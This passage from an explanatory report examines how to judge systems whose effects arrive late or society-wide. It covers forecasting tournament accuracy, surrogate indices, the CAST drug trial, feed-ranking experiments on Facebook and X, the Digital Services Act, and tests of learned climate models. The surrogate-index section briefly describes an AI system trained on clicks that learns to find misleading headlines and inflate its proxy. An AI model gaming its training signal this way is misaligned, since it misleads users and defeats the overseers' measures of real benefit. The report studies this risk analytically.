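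By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, describes some large misses:

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% | 8.6% | Yes |
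| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Both errors matter for anyone using such forecasts to plan an AI system's role in climate policy. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

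The institute then compared people's accuracy on the early questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future as much as inaccurate ones did, so a good record over three years does little to help an official decide whose view of 2100 to accept.

This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100. Thirty-eight questions are also a small sample, and the participants' scores were close together. Reciprocal scoring did appear to favour the optimists. According to the forum post, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave the lowest probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and this skill may correlate with real accuracy. The early results don't support choosing the optimists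 on that basis, because accuracy on real outcomes showed no such pattern. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### How far AI forecasters have come

Developers might hope to use AI to avoid the limits of human forecasters. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues cited several studies in which language models rivalled the human crowds on forecasting websites. The main continuing comparison is ForecastBench, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly tests models on new questions so that the answers can't have been in their training data. In October 2025, the institute still ranked superforecasters ahead of the best model. Assuming a linear trend, it projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

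The best models may therefore have matched superforecasters by late 2026, but a projection is weaker evidence than a measured result. Even then, the match would be mostly on questions about the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mainly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has an interest in stressing the limits of AI forecasts because it sells human ones. But ForecastBench began in 2024, so it cannot have tested any forecast more than about two years ahead.

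Old questions would provide longer horizons, but as with old policies, a current model has probably read the results. Researchers could avoid this by training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it about 2020. The model would have less text to learn from, and the test would cover only one thirty-year period, in a world without comparable AI.

A model that forecasts six months ahead better than every superforecaster would still be valuable to a government. It could predict next winter's energy prices or whether a bill will pass, and people could keep checking its accuracy with ordinary Brier scores. But the tournament's results give reason not to assume that the same model's forecasts for 2060 deserve trust.

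### Early measures of late outcomes

An evaluator can look for a proxy outcome instead of judging the forecaster. A proxy outcome is an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters. For example, medical researchers measure whether a tumour shrinks because they can't wait to see how long each patient lives. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes such proxies as "elusive" for the largest risks. Economists have had more success finding proxies for slow but more ordinary outcomes, such as earnings.

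Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. They need two sets of data. An experiment shows how a programme changes the early measures, but it is too recent to show the late outcome. An older set of records, which need not include the programme, shows how the early measures relate to the late outcome. In the simplest case, the estimate is

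effect on late outcome = Σ (effect on early measure × weight)

where the older records supply the weights. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point goes with a graduation rate that is 0.4 percentage points higher for mathematics and 0.5 for reading. The predicted effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 percentage points.

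The crucial assumption, surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures. If small classes also teach children to cooperate, and cooperation helps them graduate, the estimate misses that effect. The method also assumes comparability, meaning that the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both data sets. The two data sets alone are not enough to show whether these assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy can fail by any amount and the outcome has no natural limits, the data are compatible with any effect, however large or harmful.

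Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s California programme that helped people on welfare find work. A randomized trial in Riverside had followed participants for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over that time, so they could check their estimate against a known result. They set the later Riverside results aside and took the index's weights from three other places in California. The table compares their index with a simple estimate that assumes the average effect so far will last.

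| Quarters of data | Simple estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The simple estimate made after a year and a half was nearly twice the true figure, because the Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find and the early gains faded. The index came within 0.3 points of the true figure. This is evidence that early measures can predict a result more than seven years later.

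But the choice of six quarters depended on knowing the nine-year result. An official who applied the index after one quarter would have concluded that the programme hardly worked, and that quarter's data would not have shown how much longer to wait. When Athey and colleagues used the full nine years of data to test surrogacy directly, it clearly failed for indices based on three quarters or fewer. They therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several past studies, so that later evaluators can use the same early measures for similar programmes.

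The library would not protect against a new kind of programme. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict sales. People who click on informative advertisements often go on to buy, but a misleading headline attracts many clicks and no sales. Social media companies run a similar risk when they use engagement to judge what is good for their users. An AI system trained to raise the proxy would search for misleading headlines, so the training itself could cause a proxy that worked well in past data to fail. Adding a measure such as time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error but also give the system another number to inflate.

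### When the proxy improved and patients died

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case from medicine. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, reasonably believing this would save lives. The trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment worked in all of them when judged by the proxy, suppression of extra beats.

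Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the results in 1991 in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The drugs more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

The older observation was correct, since patients with fewer extra beats did live longer. But the drugs also affected survival in another way, probably by causing more dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm. In terms of the surrogate index, the real effect was

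effect through extra beats + effect by other routes

and the proxy contained only the first term. More precise measurements of heartbeats, or records from more patients, would have made doctors more confident in the wrong answer. They found the error because deaths came within months and because a comparable group took a placebo.

Judging a carbon tax by its early results could fail in the same way. An evaluator might use the fall in emissions over the first three years as a proxy for the fall over thirty. Suppose a high tax cuts emissions quickly but angers voters, who elect a government that repeals it and rules out any replacement. The early figures would look excellent because they do not include the political damage. Measuring public support as well would help. Records of earlier taxes in other countries could supply rough weights for both measures, although few of those taxes have existed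 for thirty years.

A planetary-scale decision has no older records of completed cases from which to estimate the weights, and no placebo group against which to detect the harm. Climate models can use the laws of physics to estimate how temperature would respond, but we have no comparable laws for predicting from the first years of such a programme how governments will behave in its thirtieth.

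## Social media ranking: a deployed system judged by quick signals

Social media companies already train AI systems on proxy outcomes and run them across whole societies. A feed algorithm ranks the posts each person sees and learns from clicks, replies and viewing time, which arrive within seconds. Any effects on politics or wellbeing would be systemic and might take years to appear.

### From predicted clicks to a ranked feed

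For each post that could appear in a feed, a model predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways. Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of response, such as reposting, replying or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. A platform can combine such predictions into one number:

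score = Σ (weight of response × predicted probability of response)

In the invented example below, a like is worth 1 point, a long stay 5 and a reply 10.

| Post | Like | Long stay | Reply | Score | Does the user want posts like this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the other party's voters | 5% | 8% | 6% | 1.05 | No |
| Guide to a local ballot | 20% | 6% | 1% | 0.60 | Yes |
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0.55 | Indifferent |

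A social media ranking system may show a user an insult first because the user is likely to argue with it. This prediction may be perfectly accurate, in which case a more accurate model would not fix the problem. If the user replies, the system records a success and learns to show more insults. As in RLHF, people's reactions become the training signal, but someone who writes an angry reply isn't trying to rate the post.

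Stanford University (2026) describes a study of X (formerly Twitter) which found that users engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they find palatable.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

People who reply to an insult may regret seeing it, or they may enjoy the fight. To find out which, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The newest tweets served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

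Participants rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. The table shows how ratings of the algorithm's choices differed from ratings of the newest tweets, in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings of the newest tweets varied.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
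| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose overall, but they liked its selection of political tweets less than the newest political tweets. Engagement therefore reflected what users wanted tolerably well for most tweets but poorly for political ones, where systemic effects are more worrying.

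Asking users what they want would remove only part of the problem. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that person valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want to read such attacks, and their ratings don't measure what the attacks do to a society. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally valued tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the reader's own side.

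The audit recorded reactions to single tweets on one occasion, so it doesn't show that anyone's politics changed. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

### Three months of changed feeds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a much larger test around the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could not suppress the findings. In each experiment, the researchers changed some people's feeds for about three months and compared them with people who kept the usual feed.

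In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Another experiment, described in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), removed reshared posts.

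| Change | Participants | What people saw | Measured attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share of 36.2%, against 53.7% in the usual feed | No measurable change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news | No change in polarization, but less knowledge of the news |

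The attitude measures included affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party's supporters. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight main measures, so a small sample does not explain their result. They point out that news and explicitly political posts each made up only about 7% of what a typical user saw, and that people rarely change their minds during a heated election.

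These experiments are good evidence that an ordinary user would not soon become less partisan with a different feed. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of ranking. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture effects that build up over years.

### The emergency changes

Meta also changed Facebook's usual feed, which the comparison group saw, while the experiments were running. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency measures meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (*Science*, 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues criticized Guess and colleagues for not reporting these measures.

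Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period overlapping the experiment. A rough calculation shows why this matters. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the emergency measures had removed 24% throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have shown

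59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78

so its advantage would have been about 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates do not match exactly.

Outsiders know little about the measures. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) reports that a leaked congressional memo he helped write describes only 12 of the 63. Meta withdrew some of those 12 on November 30 or in early December, before the experiment ended, so the comparison group's algorithm changed partway through. According to Jackson, the researchers stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested.

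The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. It also weakens the finding on attitudes, since Guess and colleagues may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm. But it is not evidence that attitudes would have changed under the normal one.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). They used a browser extension to intercept each person's feed and a language model to check political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence. They counted a post as hostile if it contained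 at least four of the eight.

After three days with a normal feed, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. This lasted a week, and each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. Participants then rated their warmth towards the other party's supporters from 0 to 100. The results come from the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*:

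| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 points | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. They took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so this comparison describes only the size of the change and not how long it lasts. Both intervals come close to zero. The effect on anger and sadness appeared only while people were using the feed.

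The experiment targeted hostile posts directly, while the Facebook experiments changed the order or sources of posts. This may explain why it found an effect and they did not, although the experiments also differed in platform, year and length.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, which might encourage a platform to adopt the method, but their sample was too small to rule out changes that a company would care about. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.52% in their comparison group, and even this twofold difference was not statistically significant.

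The language model in this experiment judged posts on eight criteria that clicks do not measure. A platform could use such a model as an additional evaluator when training its ranking system. Someone would still have to choose the criteria, and people who post for attention might learn to express hostility in ways the model misses.

### Why switching off may reveal little

The Facebook experiments took something away from long-time users. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this with asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would remain about as fluent as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

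*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Some users had to switch from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, some had to switch the other way, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
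|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | No significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant change | No significant change |

People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Those who left it kept following the accounts they had already found, so much of the political content stayed in their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this helps explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on attitudes.

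The explanation is plausible, but the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways nobody measured. The results also depend on what X's algorithm promoted in 2023, and another platform's algorithm could shift opinion in a different direction or not at all.

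Short experiments can also give misleading results about wellbeing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial might make smoking look healthy.

### The untreated group lives in the same society

Even a long experiment that switched the algorithm on could miss a systemic effect. Randomized trials usually assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Social networks can violate this assumption, a problem statisticians call interference, because treated and untreated users read each other's posts, watch the same television and vote for the same politicians.

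Suppose a person's hostility towards the other party is

base + a × f + b × s

Here f is 1 if the person's own feed ranks posts by engagement and 0 otherwise, and s is the share of society with engagement-ranked feeds. The number a is the effect of a person's own feed, and b is the effect of living among people with engagement-ranked feeds, including politicians who have learned that insults attract attention. Let a be 1 point and b be 8 points.

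| Situation | Own feed (f) | Society (s) | Hostility above base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group with the usual feed | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Treated group with a chronological feed | 0 | almost 1 | 8 |
| Society where nobody has engagement ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment measures a difference of 1 point, although ranking has raised hostility by 9 points. A larger sample would only make the 1-point estimate more precise. Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of roughly 12,000 people when Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States. That is about one user in 20,000, so s hardly changed.

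The value of 8 is invented, and b could be zero or negative. An experiment on scattered individuals cannot distinguish these possibilities. Some evidence suggests that ranking affects what people produce as well as what they read. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that measured a 23% increase in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval their uncivil tweets received. People who read the news encounter those politicians whatever feed they use.

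Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations where they didn't raise demand. In both cases the treated and untreated substations look alike, so a researcher who only compared the two groups would conclude that demand doesn't cause blackouts.

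### The comparison that would be needed

To measure b, researchers would have to assign whole networks or societies to different algorithms, so that each person's friends and family are in the same group as they are. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media trial that meets this condition. A good test would also run for years, include people who had never used a ranked feed, and have a public record of every major change to the algorithm.

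Such a trial would have far fewer units to compare. Imagine 40 regions with little contact between them, half with engagement ranking and half without. If average hostility normally varies between regions with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is

3 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.95 points

The trial could reliably detect an effect of about 2.7 points or more, no matter how many people lived in each region. It would easily detect the 9-point effect in the example, but roughly a third of the time it would miss effects as small as those Piccardi and colleagues measured. Regions also share national politicians and news, so some interference would remain. Countries are more separate, but there are fewer of them and they differ more. A trial of a decision that alters the global climate would have only one unit.

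Without such a trial, researchers can combine weaker evidence. Some have compared places that got internet access or social media earlier with places that got it later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that these studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, less trust and more polarization or support for populists. The comparison works only if the timing was unrelated to other causes of those changes, and it becomes impossible once every place has access.

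Models can use individual experiments to predict effects across a whole network. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a model in which misinformation spreads like a contagious disease. The researchers fitted it to data from the 2020 US election and used it to assess community notes, which are corrections written by users that appear under misleading posts. Notes considerably reduce sharing of the posts that carry them, but the model predicted little change in total exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts spread many posts before a note appeared and many other posts never got one. Later observations confirmed that notes arrived too late to reduce engagement with misinformation significantly. People could check this network-wide prediction only because misinformation spreads within hours or days.

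### Oversight under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has made platforms responsible for systemic risks without waiting for scientists to settle how large the effects are. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to elections, public debate and mental wellbeing. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing their ranking algorithms. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

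The Act also gives approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks. This responds to the problem with the Facebook study, where outsiders could not find out what Meta had changed or when. Bagchi and colleagues think the Act could support independent audits if regulators enforce it properly. They also note that platforms do not register even major changes to their algorithms, whereas scientists register their experiments in advance.

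The first large platforms published their risk assessments and audit reports in late 2024. The detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect only in October 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to give researchers access to public data.

These duties give evaluators better evidence, but not the missing comparison. A company could run careful experiments on individual users, honestly report that its feed has no measurable effect on polarization, and still miss everything that b represents. An auditor who checked the experiments would find nothing wrong. Internal data would help researchers reconstruct past changes and build better models of how posts spread. To learn more about the effect on a society, regulators could ask a platform to introduce a major ranking change in randomly chosen countries first and keep the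 old system in the others for several years. The Act does not require this, and a company that believed the change was profitable or made people safer would have reason to object to the delay.

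## Learned climate models: projecting conditions nobody has observed

Regulators could compare countries with different ranking systems, but climate scientists have only one atmosphere, so they use models to estimate how it will change. Some of these models now learn from data, using much the same machine learning methods as AI weather models.

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI weather models on a total of 178 tropical cyclones by comparing the forecasts with the storms' actual paths. A model called FGN located the storm more accurately than Europe's leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. FGN's peak winds were too weak, so its developers know what to improve. Governments planning sea walls or deciding whether to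 cool the planet deliberately have to use a projection for 2080 before anyone can test it in this way.

### Six hours at a time

A learned atmosphere model starts from the current state of the air, meaning its temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a global grid. In a typical design, a neural network M predicts the state six hours later:

state in six hours = M(state now, ocean temperatures)

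The model then uses its own prediction as the next starting point. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, while a simulation from 2026 to 2080 takes about 79,000. Developers usually fit M to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

The main attraction of learned climate models is speed. ACE2 (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) simulates about 1,500 years in a day, so researchers can run it many times to estimate how often rare events occur. But like most of these models, it covers only the atmosphere, so researchers have to supply the ocean temperatures. SamudrACE adds a learned ocean, but according to *GCMagicc v1* (2026), SamudrACE was trained on a simulated pre-industrial climate with constant conditions, so it has no examples of global warming to learn from.

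Physics-based climate models calculate how air moves from the laws of motion and heat. Clouds and turbulence are too small for their grids, so modellers represent these with simplified formulas called parameterizations, many of them fitted to observations. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, keeps the equations for large-scale air movement and replaces the parameterizations with a neural network:

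rate of change = equations of motion + learned effect of clouds, radiation and other processes

If the equations hold in a warmer climate, at least part of the model should still work there. The learned part may not.

### Reproducing past decades

The most obvious way to test a climate model without waiting for future outcomes is a hindcast, in which researchers train the model on part of the historical record and test whether it reproduces a later part. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared hindcasts from eight learned models. Training was supposed to use only data from 1979 to 2014, but one model's training data ran to mid-2016. The models then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024, using observed ocean temperatures.

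Henn and colleagues did not allow carbon dioxide levels as an input. Because carbon dioxide rises steadily, a model can use it to infer the date and memorize when particular events happened, such as major El Niños (periods of unusual warmth in the tropical Pacific). Such a model would look accurate on the training years without having learned how the atmosphere works.

Most of the learned models had smaller average errors than the physics-based model that Henn and colleagues included for comparison, partly because the learned models had trained on ERA5, which was also used to measure the errors. But three of the learned models, ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, clearly underestimated how much warmer 2015–2024 was than the training years. In a later analysis of the same simulations, *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) found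 that ACE2.1's average temperature was 0.09 °C too high in the training years and 0.60 °C too low in the test years.

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, had already found a similar lag in two AI weather models and an earlier version of ACE2. The models' winter temperatures over northern land resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. ACE2's error was largest in the regions and seasons where the climate had changed most.

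A hindcast can therefore catch a model that has learned the average climate but not its warming, though it will miss errors that appear only when the ocean is warmer than at any time in the record. Supplying the observed ocean temperatures also removes much of the difficulty, since someone projecting the climate of 2080 has to predict the ocean temperatures too. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, calls such historical tests necessary but insufficient.

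### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Researchers can test how a model handles unprecedented conditions by withholding past extremes from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. To imitate one, the researchers removed every training sample that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, then tested the model on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class.

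Removing the strong cyclones took out a quarter of the training data, so the researchers trained a control version with a different quarter missing and all the strong cyclones left in. Two other versions lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, making 25 models, including five trained on the full data. Each model took about a week to train on four processors, so the experiment used about 700 processor-days.

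A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and control versions reached pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa), the threshold for Category 5 in this study. The training data for the version without strong cyclones contained no tropical pressure below 988 hPa. All of that version's forecasts showed Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The results for all 20 storms were similar. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, this version weakened the storm towards the range it had learned.

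Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted the storms' paths about as well as the full version, and it scored about the same on global weather and weaker cyclones. An evaluator who used only those scores would have approved it.

FourCastNet could apply some of what it had learned in one ocean to another, provided the same physical process was at work. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones had still learned from those elsewhere, and it correctly predicted that storms in the western Pacific would intensify. For three of the 13 storms there, it did about as well as the full version. The version trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better in that ocean than the version that had seen no strong cyclones anywhere. However, every version's training data included storms outside the tropics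 with equally low pressure, and these did not help. Such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme, but they expect other models that learn in a similar way to share the weakness. Chalumeau and colleagues' better results for newer models do not contradict this, because those models had strong cyclones in their training data. If the weakness is general, simulating thousands of years with a learned climate model may not show how often unprecedented storms will occur, because the model may never produce one.

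Withholding extreme events from training can reveal a failure that average scores conceal. But researchers can withhold only events that have already happened, and all 20 test storms formed in roughly today's climate. Success on them would not have shown that the model could handle an ocean two degrees warmer.

### An ocean two degrees warmer

To test that directly, researchers raise the ocean temperature by the same amount everywhere and see how the simulated atmosphere responds. Nobody has observed such an ocean, so there is no ground truth, but physicists understand some of the responses well, and physics-based models consistently produce them. For instance, land should warm more than the ocean, partly because dry surfaces have less water to evaporate.

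Henn and colleagues ran their models with the ocean 2 °C and 4 °C warmer. ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 wrongly predicted that land would cool. These were the same three models that had underestimated recent warming, so the hindcast was a useful but incomplete check. The two ArchesWeather models reproduced recent warming more closely but still missed the extra warming over land.

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, compared three learned models with AM4, a physics-based one, after warming the ocean by 2 °C:

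| Model | Land warms more than ocean | Extra warming high above the tropics | Rise in extreme tropical rain per °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM4 (physics-based) | Yes | Yes | 4.6% |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | Yes | Yes | 3.8% |
| cBottle (fully learned) | No | Weak | 4.5% |
| ACE2 (fully learned) | No, and some land cools | Weak | 3.1% |

All three learned models predicted more rain, and by plausible amounts. Zhang and Merlis suggest the models could learn this from present-day weather, because warm air already holds more water vapour than cold air, and heavy rain already falls where vapour is plentiful. Even here, some of the agreement seems to come from offsetting errors. In the warmer climate, strong rain began at too low a level of water vapour but increased too little at the highest levels.

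NeuralGCM's better temperatures suggest that its equations of motion helped, but the model still had problems. It cooled the upper atmosphere too much, its circulation between the tropics and higher latitudes differed substantially from AM4's, and some runs became unstable. DLESyM, a fully learned model in Henn and colleagues' comparison, also predicted land warming fairly well without such equations. However, its method fills in ocean temperatures over the continents, and these filled-in values also rose by 2 °C, which may have made the task easier.

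The warmed-ocean test can detect a model that contradicts well-understood physics. It is much less useful where physics-based models disagree, as they do about how clouds will respond to warming. If a learned model differs from AM4 on clouds, the test cannot show which is wrong.

### Treating a simulator as the real world

Researchers can test a learned climate model on future conditions by treating a physics-based model's simulations as the truth. In this "perfect-model" test, they train the learned model on some of the simulations and check its predictions against others, including some of much warmer climates. They can do this for any future the physics-based model can simulate.

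*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 connected to a very simple ocean model. Its developers trained it on simulated climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. It accurately reproduced the climate at three times that level, which lies between two of the levels used in training.

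The model failed when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. The ocean warmed at a reasonable pace, but the atmosphere jumped almost immediately to its final state. Eos' *A Step Toward AI Modeling of the Whole Earth System* explains that physical laws require a slower response. Clark and colleagues trace the error to the training data, in which high carbon dioxide always came with a warm ocean, so the model could not learn their separate effects.

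To separate them, Clark and colleagues ran nine more physics-based simulations. The ocean warmed by 1 °C a year for five years, while carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days, to between a quarter and four times a central value. A new version trained partly on these simulations accurately reproduced both the sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a 4 °C warmer ocean. It needed about 25% less training data than the earlier version, so the range of conditions in the data mattered more than the amount.

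A perfect-model test shows whether a learned model can reproduce the behaviour of its parent, the physics-based model, in conditions outside the training data. It cannot detect the parent's own mistakes. If the parent forms too few clouds as the climate warms, a learned model that copies this exactly will still score perfectly. The test also covers only the conditions that researchers think to include. Clark and colleagues knew which simulations to add because the sudden quadrupling had exposed the gap.

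### Conservation laws and agreement between models

Researchers can detect some errors without knowing the correct result. Air, water and energy cannot appear from nowhere, so researchers can check whether their totals in a simulation balance. They can also examine the flow of energy between the Earth and space. When the surface warms, the planet should lose more energy to space, which limits the warming. In Zhang and Merlis's test of cBottle, the simulated planet gained energy instead, mainly because it reflected less sunlight. If the ocean had been free to respond, warming would have led to more warming without limit.

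However, cBottle's energy response was stable when Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the ocean, which is closer to what happens during an El Niño. A model can therefore pass an energy check under familiar conditions but fail it under the conditions people want to know about.

Passing a physical check is also weak evidence of accuracy. ACE2 exactly conserves dry air and moisture because its developers built in corrections, yet it predicted that some land would cool when the ocean warmed. Clark and colleagues balance the energy in their new model by changing the temperature by the same small amount everywhere after each step. With this correction, the total energy would balance even if the model had put the Arctic's heat in the tropics. Sun and colleagues checked a different physical rule, the balance between wind and pressure in a cyclone. Forecasts from the full version of FourCastNet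 violated it about as badly as those from the version trained without strong cyclones, so this check would not have identified the dangerous version.

Another option is to compare several models and treat disagreement as a warning. Landsberg and colleagues measured the variance between models' monthly land temperatures, after subtracting each model's own average. The units are squared degrees:

| Group of models | Conditions | Variance between models |
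|---|---|---|
| Five physics-based models | 1979–2014 | 2.18 |
| Five AI models | 1979–2014 | 0.73 |
| Five AI models | Ocean 2 °C warmer | 1.42 |

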